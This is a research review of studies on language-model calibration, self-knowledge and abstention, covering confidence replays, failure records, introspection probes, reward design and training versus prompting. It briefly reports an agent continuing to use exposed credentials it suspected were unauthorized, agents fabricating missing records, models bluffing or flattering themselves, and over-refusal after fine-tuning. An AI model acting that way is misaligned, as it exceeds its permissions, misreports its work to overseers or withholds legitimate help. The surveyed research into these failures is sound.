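*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer record in the prompt. Each model first played 50 rounds of a multiple-choice quiz, stating its confidence each time. Raising its stated confidence from 90% to 99% increased the reward for a right answer from 55 points to 60 and the penalty for a wrong one from 87 to 187. The researchers then included all 50 rounds in the prompt before each new question, with running averages and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT".

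Across four models and three sets of questions, the replay alone reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.311 to 0.279. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it much more, to 0.166, and combining the two reduced it to 0.130. The replay barely changed discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, raising it from 0.641 to 0.658 when used alone and lowering it from 0.692 to 0.677 when added to step-by-step reasoning.

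The models don't seem to have needed much of the replay's detail. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, and 100 rounds made a small Llama model's calibration worse on one set of questions. Even the scoring may not have mattered. In one comparison, Fang and colleagues used a linear rule instead, under which a right answer at confidence c earns c − 1/4 and a wrong one loses the same amount. They say that this rule also rewards honest estimates, but it doesn't. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is

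(2q − 1)(c − 1/4),

so whenever q is above 50%, the best strategy is to claim as much confidence as possible. A replay scored by this rule worked almost as well as the original. The models were probably responding to something simpler than the scores, such as the number of wrong answers or the label.

### Matching the record to the task

Replaying the same record before every question can show a model that it is generally overconfident, but not which questions it will miss. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a different part of the record for each task. They store a model's past attempts along with its stated confidence, the outcome, and a lesson it wrote after learning the outcome. When the model finishes a new task, a program finds 50 past attempts at similar tasks with similar confidence and calculates how many succeeded. The model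 then reads these records, names any mistake it keeps making, and revises its confidence. The final estimate is the average of the program's success rate and the model's revised confidence.

Giving newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, their own failure record improved both calibration and discrimination. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in apps, average discrimination rose from 0.72 to 0.86. The record had to be relevant. On reasoning questions, success rates from randomly chosen past attempts had a discrimination of 0.494, no better than guessing.

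When the researchers dropped the 10% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's AppWorld attempts with the lowest estimates, the success rate among the rest rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. Nearly all the dropped attempts were failures, since dropping only failures would have raised the rate to 89.4%.

However, a program did the dropping and supplied half of each estimate. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters were worse at using the record to revise their confidence, while the program's success rates stayed nearly as good. The method also estimates confidence after an attempt, so it doesn't show that a model would decline a task in advance.

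The grades also have to come from outside the model. When Zhang and colleagues let models grade their own attempts, the record was worse than one with no outcomes, because the models marked their most confident mistakes as successes. Records from another model were usable but less accurate on most of the tests. So a model's own record contains some information about its particular weaknesses, as well as about which tasks are hard for all models.

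### Is failing better than hearing a score?

No study seems to have compared the two directly. Fang and colleagues varied the length and scoring of their replay but never replaced it with a single summary score. The contract results look better than Wang's, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the experience of failing. The models in the contract experiment had an explicit penalty for mistakes and an instruction to learn from them. Some of the largest improvements in that experiment were in Claude Sonnet models, and Wang tested no Claude models.

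Researchers could easily adapt the contract experiment. Exactly half of the contracts are too hard for every model, so they could add a sentence saying this to the system prompt and compare the profits with those of models that have to find out by failing. Nobody appears to have tried this, or to have repeated the original experiment on models released in 2026. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

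Experience seems to do little to reduce a model's overconfidence if nobody tells it how it did. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and models to predict their scores on several tasks, then estimate them afterwards. People typically lowered their estimates, while the models, if anything, tended to raise theirs. In a game of identifying drawings, Gemini predicted an average score of 10.03 out of 20, got 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40.

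Barkan and colleagues found something similar when they asked models for a new estimate after every step of long programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Sonnet models had learned well from the contracts. One likely reason is that the models were told whether they had succeeded on the contracts but not on the steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports that agents were less well calibrated after a task than before it.

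Even a verdict may not be enough. In another of Wang's experiments, models received feedback on their performance in one domain and then bet points on further answers. For most of the 15 models, bets in that domain ended up about the same as bets in an unrelated one. (A model that became more cautious everywhere would also show no difference.)

Leaving a failure in view can even do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that call software tools. With a failed call on record, the model's next call was an exact copy 19% of the time, though the model would never have written that call before the attempt. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. According to the paper, it helps to change the context without repeating the failed action. A short summary could do that, which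 is one reason it might work better than a full replay.

But a stated assessment can change behavior without containing any information. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, interrupted models' reasoning with either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", regardless of the question. The models then chose whether to answer or use a tool. In nine small and medium-sized models, doubt raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence. Only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, about 2 points above chance.

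A stated score could have the same effect even if it were false. The data format for Wang's experiment includes a marker for trials with false scores. Such trials could show whether the models were using the content of their records, but the paper reports no results from them.

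## Why can a model recognize a limit and still act against it?

A model can have an accurate description of its limits in its prompt and still attempt tasks it is likely to fail. This has at least four possible explanations. The model's internal state may contain signs of trouble that it can't detect. It may recognize the trouble but not act on it. Its training may have rewarded guessing, so that it answers even when unsure. Or a request for help may suppress caution that it would otherwise have expressed.

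Several of these could be true at once, and each could lead to the same wrong answer. But they predict different experimental results.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The model can't read the signal | Researchers can detect the trouble in the model's internal activity, but the model can't report it when asked |
| Recognition doesn't govern action | The model names the problem and carries on anyway |
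| Training rewards guessing | The model answers at low confidence by default, but less often when mistakes have a stated cost |
| A request for help crowds out caution | The same model expresses caution or omits it, depending on what the user wants |

The remedies differ too. A better prompt might counteract a habit of guessing, but it can't help a model report something it has no way to detect.

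### Damage that a model can't report

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, looked for an equivalent of the patient who doesn't know he is paralyzed. They quantized four models, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory, in this case with 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16. They then asked the original and quantized versions whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights used.

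The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit versions reported compression more often, but others didn't, and the answers varied widely with the compression method. Izawa and colleagues attribute these changes to general deterioration, not awareness.

They also showed the models their own writing, an idea they took from the stroke patients who became aware of their paralysis after seeing on video that an arm wasn't moving. It didn't help consistently, probably because the writing, unlike the video, contained so little evidence. A classifier the researchers trained to identify the version from its text was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

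A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, identified the level of compression almost perfectly from the first compressed layer onward. The models' internal activity therefore contained this information, even though the models didn't report it.

Training partly closed the gap. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights, shared by the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions, and taught the models to state their precision. All four models learned to do this perfectly, even when the question used new wording. But they failed when the researchers used a different compression method, and the 8-bit versions all reported 16 bits. Even changing one setting of the original method sharply reduced accuracy, and training on two methods didn't solve the problem.

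Izawa and colleagues conclude that models have the signal but lack the circuitry to use it. Their results also fit a less interesting explanation. Changing a model's weights changes its internal activity on the same prompt, so a classifier with labeled examples can learn to tell the versions apart even if nothing in that activity indicates a problem. The failure on new compression methods suggests that there may be no general sign of compression for a model to detect. And since the 8-bit versions wrote almost the same text as the originals, a model that reported no problem may have been nearly right.

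Models can report some other internal changes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as "bread", while a model was working. They told the model this might happen and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". In one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of the injections and never reported one that hadn't happened.

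When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms on 7.3% of trials. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts the training hadn't covered, without increasing false alarms. The model could evidently detect more than it reported. The researchers suspect that training models to deny having thoughts also makes them deny changes they can detect.

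But training also gave the model its ability to detect injected concepts. Before that training, the base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. An injected concept such as bread may also be easier to report than imprecise weights, because the model already has a word for it. Neither experiment tested whether a model can detect that it is about to get a question wrong.

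### Self-descriptions that fit any model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, with a separate rate for each academic subject. Others covered cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking company policy.

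When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers matched the models' behavior at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behavior slightly better still, with an average correlation of 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's self-description is mostly a theory of AI assistants in general.

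The models' self-descriptions were also flattering. In evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. Larger, more advanced models were not detectably better at identifying their own tendencies.

One evaluation asked how well a model would do in different subjects. The models' self-descriptions had a correlation of only 0.06 with their actual results. The average score of the other models had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's results, so the models mostly found the same subjects hard. A model had few weaknesses of its own to know about, and it could have predicted its results well by knowing which subjects are hard for AI models in general. Even when the models saw the exact questions, their predictions reached a correlation of only 0.43.

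These results help explain why developers want to give a model a record of its failures. But another model used that record to predict the first model's behavior better than the first model did (0.28 against 0.19). Training a model on its own record taught it to make some narrow predictions but also changed its behavior, so its answers partly described how it behaved before the training.

Still, a model could be bad at predicting its average behavior but good at detecting uncertainty about a particular answer. Similarly, a person may not know how often she forgets names but can tell when she has forgotten one.

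### Naming the obstacle and carrying on

In some cases, a model has clearly noticed the problem. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

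Chen and colleagues at Salesforce built a test for this kind of failure. They altered ordinary tasks so that an agent could not properly complete them. One task asked for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. Some tasks lacked something the agent needed, and others had conflicting or unclear requirements. The rest were traps, where the obstacle became apparent only after the agent had started. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was supposed to stop and write a file explaining why.

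The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, but met the full standard in only 26. In the other 28 of those 54, it seems at first sight that the agent recognized the obstacle but did not let this guide its actions.

But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap doesn't measure how much recognizing a limit affects what the agent does. To meet the full standard, the agent also had to avoid inventing a result, write the file itself and give the correct reason. The totals don't distinguish an agent that failed because it stopped and explained the problem without writing the file from one that failed because it made up the six missing records.

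Recognition is also hard to score. A program looked for certain cues in the log of the agent's work, so it might have counted an agent that mentioned finding only five records but didn't conclude that the other six never existed. Finally, the researchers didn't vary recognition. To measure its effect, they could have told the agent about the obstacle in a random half of the runs and compared how often it stopped.

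The gap also depended on the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and controls when it stops. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to improve the harness without changing the model's weights. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three new versions, and the search kept whichever version scored best.

When the search scored only blocked tasks, the number that met the full standard rose from 29 to 60 out of 64. The published percentages imply that the agent identified the obstacle in 43 tasks at the start of this search and 62 at the end. The share of recognized obstacles that led to a proper stop therefore rose from 67% to 97%. The new harness made the agent better at recognizing obstacles as well as at acting on what it recognized.

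These gains were on the same tasks that the search used to choose the harness. A version could score highest because it suited those tasks, or by luck, since each version attempted each task only once.

Little of the improvement carried over to new tasks. In separate customer-service tasks for an online shop, the search raised the score from 27 to 39 out of 64. On 32 new blocked tasks, the agent met the standard on 8 with the original harness and 8 with the chosen one. On 32 new ordinary tasks, its successes fell from 19 to 9. It didn't wrongly abandon any of these, so the drop seems to have come from failed attempts rather than refusals.

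A second search also rewarded the agent for completing ordinary tasks. The resulting harness met the standard on 10 of the new blocked tasks and completed 19 of the ordinary ones. This harness avoided the loss of useful work, but its two extra successes on blocked tasks could easily be luck. Every version failed on all eleven new traps. The researchers didn't fully test the chosen harnesses on new blocked command-line tasks, so it is unknown whether the largest gains would have carried over.

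They also tried a harness that could write the explanatory file without the agent. It produced 53 valid files for the 64 blocked tasks, but the agent wrote none of them, so it got no credit. This result is not evidence that the agent's own judgment controls what it does, though a company that only wants the work to stop might be satisfied with such a harness, or with the outside enforcement in Wang's experiment.

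### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers train and test models. Part of the problem starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as an obscure person's birthday, which a model can't work out from other birthdays and must have learned. According to their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at the end of this stage, even if the text contained no errors.

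A model could avoid many of these mistakes by saying "I don't know". But most tests give no more credit for that than for a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right.

On tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Developers who want to do well on these tests therefore have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing.

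A habit like this could persist despite a clear instruction. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. One question is limited evidence, but the differing answers suggest that the model probably didn't know the date and answered anyway.

The proposed remedy is for each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. This would change the main tests rather than only add a few new ones for made-up answers, because developers would still have a reason to reward guessing if the main tests stayed the same.

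Guessing is provably the best strategy under ordinary grading, but that doesn't prove that grading is why models guess. They might also have learned it from text in which people who don't know an answer usually say nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lowered abstention recall by only one or two points in one family of models, so rewards for correct answers don't always have a large effect. A better test would train two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers.

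The argument also predicts only a model's default behavior. A model that has learned to guess when mistakes carry no penalty may still hold back when they do.

### When the user wants a plan

A user's request can discourage caution even if nobody mentions scores or penalties. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business scenarios in which it is easy to mistake correlation for causation. In one, firms that adopted AI had labor costs 15% lower on average than other firms. AI may have caused the savings, or those firms may have differed in size or industry.

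In the academic version, Okumura asked the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical version, the models had to advise on a management decision and provide something to use at a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another factor that could explain the result.

The four models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and two versions of Claude, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They responded cautiously 92–100% of the time in the academic version and 7–18% of the time in the practical one. Nearly all the cautious practical responses came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" instead of how to propose or explain a plan. In the other five scenarios, only 1 of 200 practical responses was cautious.

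Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice in terms of causal relationships. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the responses that hadn't been cautious became cautious. This is strong evidence that the models could identify the problem, even though they had failed to mention it when the user wanted a recommendation.

It is weaker evidence that a wish to be helpful suppressed the models' caution. Both the academic prompt and the request to reconsider mentioned causal relationships, which the scoring looked for, but the practical prompt didn't. The models may simply have answered the question they were asked each time. A fairer comparison would include an academic prompt that doesn't mention causes and a practical one that does.

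"Suppression" also implies that the model recognized the problem and didn't mention it, but it may never have checked for one until the user raised the subject. Similarly, someone drafting a speech for her boss may not stop to ask whether the figures support it. An experiment on the text alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but looking for the relevant doubt in the model's internal activity might.

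The exact figures are unreliable for other reasons too. Okumura used only Japanese prompts, all about AI in business. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own, and Okumura checked 50 of Claude's practical responses by hand. The experiment also had no system prompt, so it tested a conflict between caution and the user's request, not between two standing instructions. A developer's warning might have made the practical responses more careful.

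Chen and colleagues also found that asking an agent to reconsider can help. On customer-service tasks, one neutral request corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and reversed only 2.5% of the right ones. But when an agent failed to stop on the command-line tasks, a similar request never led to a response that met the full standard.

### Does confidence control abstention?

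Recognition influences action if changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this influence by measuring each model's confidence when it had to answer, using the probabilities it assigned to the options, and comparing that confidence with its choices once it could decline.

GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would decline a question far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily the model could look up relevant information, with an effect about ten times as large. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. It was therefore far from guessing whenever it had any chance of being right, although the prompt did tell it to be careful.

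The researchers then changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favored an answer over declining and 25 on which it was more hesitant, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets. Adding that difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions raised its confidence, and subtracting it lowered its confidence. The model declined 28% of these questions without intervention, 7% with the strongest push toward confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

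This shows that an internal state can control abstention, but that state may not be purely confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to declining. The difference between the sets may therefore partly represent an inclination to decline, and strengthening that inclination would unsurprisingly make the model decline more. The researchers estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of declining.

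The final phase tested the threshold rule. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, and their earlier confidence still predicted which questions they declined. So they combined the rule with a judgment about each question, rather than merely becoming more cautious about all of them.

They didn't follow the rule exactly. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

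1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in percentage points. A model that followed the rule perfectly would switch when the threshold equaled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it often declined questions that the rule told it to answer.

The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely worked for Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective one. A developer who tried only the original wording could easily have wrongly concluded that Gemma was unable to follow the rule.

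A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of questions when it first had the option, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. This was reasonable, since rare abstentions are hard to explain. But the exclusion limits the finding to models that abstained more often, and a failure of control is still possible in models that rarely abstain.

Even GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. If the option to decline didn't otherwise change its answers, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. That would mean it declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong (its abstention recall) and 53% of those it would have got right (its false abstention rate), a difference of only 10 percentage points.

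The model could have done much better by using its confidence to decide which questions to decline. On a separate set of similar questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.90. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, declining the same number of questions, least confident first, would have left answers that were about 94% correct by a rough estimate, compared with 69%.

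One possible reason is that abstention depends on more than one kind of confidence. The researchers also showed each model its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the other confidence measure did, but they helped predict abstention even after controlling for that measure. The model may have been acting partly on a less accurate judgment. Kumaran and colleagues therefore have good evidence that confidence affects what a model does, but not that the effect is strong enough to make the model abstain when it should.

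### Is the fault in belief or control?

Wang draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Barkan and colleagues about why models take on tasks they can't do. Models that received their own scores didn't act on them, so Wang attributes the problem to control and concludes that safer agents need outside constraints, "not better self-knowledge". Barkan and colleagues attribute it to mistaken beliefs, because their models made reasonable decisions about contracts given their estimated chances of success, but overestimated those chances.

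Plenty of evidence shows that the estimates are too high. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

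More recent models still overestimate their abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their performance fell.

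Much of Wang's disagreement with Barkan and colleagues comes from what each counts as knowing. Suppose a prompt tells a model that it gets 30% of spatial reasoning questions right. The model estimates that it has a 90% chance of getting a new one right, and answers. Under Wang's comparison, this would be a failure to act on knowledge, because the score was in the prompt, but Barkan and colleagues would consider it a reasonable decision based on a bad estimate.

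Both descriptions fit the behavior, but they suggest different remedies. If the model never applied the score to the question, it needs a better estimate. If it lowered its estimate to 30% and answered anyway, a better estimate won't help. Wang's main comparison doesn't separate these cases, so it can't support the claim that self-knowledge isn't the problem.

The contract experiment has the opposite weakness, since the models gave their estimates and decisions together and may have chosen the estimates to match the decisions. The stakes were also unusually clear. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a model can act on its beliefs, but a poor guide to whether it will when it isn't asked to state them.

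The tasks differ in how closely the judgment is tied to the action. In the contract experiment, the model made the judgment and the decision together, and its decisions matched its estimates almost perfectly. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence separately, and it predicted abstention much less closely. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agent had to remember a judgment during a long task and then take a specific action based on it, which it often failed to do. A judgment may have less control over an action when more comes between them. This is only a hypothesis, because the three studies also used different models, tasks and measures.

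The differences between tasks can therefore reconcile most of the evidence, though not the broad conclusions. Inflated beliefs explain bad decisions about short tasks with stated stakes well. Weak control is more plausible in long tasks where the agent identifies an obstacle itself and carries on. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of weak control than Wang does, because their agent identified the obstacle rather than merely having the information in its prompt. In some cases, though, the agent may have believed that it could get around the obstacle, so its mistake would still be an inflated belief.

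An experiment could test both explanations on the same tasks. Researchers would give a model its scores and state the penalty for a mistake. They would then ask it to estimate its chance of success on each task in one conversation and to decide whether to attempt the task in another. The problem would be one of belief if the scores didn't change its estimates, and one of control if the estimates fell below the break-even confidence but the model attempted the tasks anyway.

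## Does training to abstain work better than instructing?

If models guess because their training rewarded guessing, changing the training is the obvious remedy. Researchers have tried this since at least 2023, and trained models now usually abstain more selectively than the same models given only instructions. But few experiments compare the two methods on equal terms, and in several of them the trained models also received instructions.

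### Fine-tuning on a model's own failures

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, fine-tunes a model to decline questions it can't answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of it as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They asked the model each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge and replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the whole set.

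This labeling counts a question as known even if the model gets it right only once in 256 attempts, so the training pushes the model to answer questions it would almost always get wrong. The labels also stay fixed while the model changes. And they suit only the model that produced them, so a developer has to repeat the sampling for every new model.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that prompting alone doesn't give good calibration, and that models need training to judge their own answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) supports this. It found that fine-tuning a model to judge whether individual claims were true worked better than prompting it or using a probe, even on material unlike the training data. This is evidence only about monitoring, since the models judged claims without having to decide whether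 to make them.

### Setting the price of a mistake

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention such as "I don't know". In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) changed only the score for a wrong answer, deducting λ points, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses.

To see how the penalty affects abstention, suppose the model attempts a question eight times, with R right answers, W wrong ones and the rest abstentions. Training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for that question, which is

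(R − λW)/8.

An abstention scores 0, so training encourages it when the average is below 0, or R < λW. Adding λR to both sides and rearranging gives

R/(R + W) < λ/(1 + λ).

The left side is the share of the model's answers that are right, and the right side is the break-even confidence, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 83% for a penalty of 5 and 91% for a penalty of 10. If the model gives four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, 57% of its answers are right, so a penalty of 1 discourages abstaining on that question and a penalty of 5 encourages it. Kalai and colleagues use the same formula in reverse, starting with a threshold and working out the penalty.

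Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1. They say that any group of attempts with a right answer discourages abstention, but by the formula, a group does so only when its right answers outnumber its wrong ones.

To test whether the break-even point matters in practice, they also trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, giving −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for abstaining. This puts the break-even confidence at 25%, 50% and 75%. The versions declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the test questions. Compared with the second version, the third had 6.1 percentage points fewer right answers and 3.6 points fewer wrong ones. So about 63% of the lost answers were right, which is within the expected range of 50% to 75%. The same calculation for the first and second versions gives only 13%, when it should be between 25% and 50%, so the models followed their break-even points only loosely.

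The results of training also depend on the grader. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a rule-based program instead of a language model, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got almost none right. If a grader marks correct answers as wrong, answering is risky even when the model is right, so the model learns to decline.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests that the same reward may also work for a strong model but fail for a weaker one. The paper examined when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. Whether a model stayed honest depended on the ratio of two payoffs, and the turning point was close to 1/p, where p was the model's success rate before training. That is about 1.3 for a model that succeeds 77% of the time and 1.16 for one that succeeds 86% of the time. The prediction isn't exact, because some runs slightly below the turning point stayed honest.

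### How one company trains abstention

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a released model with 501 billion weights, to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. The company calls this part of the training knowledge calibration.

The company generated short questions from web pages in Beam's training data, such as which Texas newspaperman was credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili", and had Beam answer them from memory. At first Beam rarely abstained, and reinforcement learning can't reward something that the model never does. The developers therefore began by fine-tuning Beam on a small set of examples from an earlier version, about two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third correct answers. They chose abstentions on questions that the earlier version otherwise got wrong.

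They then chose questions for reinforcement learning by having the model try each candidate 16 times. If all 16 attempts earned the same reward, they discarded the question, since there was nothing to compare. They sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each, so that the model saw both questions it should answer and questions it should decline. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering and abstaining again break even at 50% confidence.

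During this training, Beam made fewer confident errors, while its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same. Reflection AI also compared low and high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Of the questions the model declined at low effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. Other researchers had found that reasoning training can make models abstain less, but these results show that a developer can counteract much of this effect.

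Knowledge calibration made up only about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mix, apparently for one specialist model that the company later merged into Beam. The rest of the mix trained other things, so a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the calibration training caused the improvement, though it is the most likely cause. The comparison also doesn't show whether a good instruction would have achieved the same improvement.

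### Abstaining from assigned topics

The most thorough comparison of training and prompting is *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025), which tried both ways of making models refuse all questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers. The models knew plenty about rivers, so the experiment tested how well they applied an assigned rule, not whether they recognized their own limits.

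A good method for making a model avoid the topic of rivers should also make it refuse questions about the Nile, but not questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. The researchers took 394 topics from a hierarchical database and wrote test questions for each with help from GPT-4o. They compared two kinds of prompt, activation steering, and two kinds of fine-tuning. The first prompt told the model to avoid the topic, and the second added six worked examples with reasoning. Some of the fine-tuned models were then also trained to prefer one response over another.

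The table averages the results for the four models on which the researchers tried every method.

| Method | Refused questions on the topic | Refused questions on sub-topics | Wrongly refused questions on related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78% | 54% | 21% |
| Prompt with examples | 92% | 72% | 33% |
| Steering | 87% | 61% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning with preference training | 63% | 46% | 15% |

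Across all the models tested, refusal rates were 21 to 26 percentage points lower for sub-topics than for topics with prompting and steering, but only 7 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning. A prompted model was therefore more likely than a fine-tuned one to refuse questions about rivers but answer questions about the Nile.

Fine-tuning had an advantage here because the training data included as many questions about sub-topics as about the topic itself. The prompt with examples included two sub-topic questions, and the plain prompt included none. Fine-tuning with preference training also used sub-topic questions but still lost about 17 points, so this advantage can't fully explain the results.

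On all four models that Vasisht and colleagues tested, fine-tuning wrongly refused more questions on related topics than steering did, and on three it refused more than the plain prompt did. Yet their introduction says that prompting and steering lead to over-refusal. The mistake seems to come from how they summarize the trade-off. They compare the share of sub-topic questions that a model refuses with the share of related questions that it answers, and treat a small gap as a good balance. But a large gap can mean that a model refuses too little, which was the usual problem with the plain prompt.

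When wrong refusals are subtracted from correct refusals on sub-topics, fine-tuning and steering score nearly the same, just under 0.5, and both kinds of prompt score lower. Fine-tuning applies a rule more widely, which helps on questions about the Nile but hurts on questions about the ocean. It also did badly on combined topics, such as drinking alcohol in parks, where fine-tuned models answered fewer than half of the related questions they should have answered.

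### The same model on the same questions

Fewer studies compare training with instructions for uncertainty. The best are by Wei and colleagues and by Mohamadi and colleagues, but each has a complication.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on new CRAG questions and on three other sets. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. Here are the averages for the harder version of the test, in which the models couldn't consult any documents.

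| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
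| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

R-Tuning and reinforcement learning made the Llama model abstain about equally often. After R-Tuning, the model was no more accurate on the questions it still answered, as if it had skipped questions at random. But reinforcement learning removed more than half of its wrong answers and hardly any of its right ones. The two methods resemble prompts A and B in the worked example at the start, so training a model to abstain doesn't guarantee that it abstains on the right questions.

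The trained models apparently received the same prompt as the others, so the experiment compares an instruction with an instruction plus training and doesn't test training alone. The experiment also included only one instruction, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. The advantage of training was smaller in larger models. On CRAG questions with documents available, reinforcement learning cut wrong answers by 24 percentage points in the Llama model with 8 billion weights, but by only about 9 points in a Qwen model with 32 billion and a Llama model with 70 billion, both of which had made fewer mistakes to begin with.

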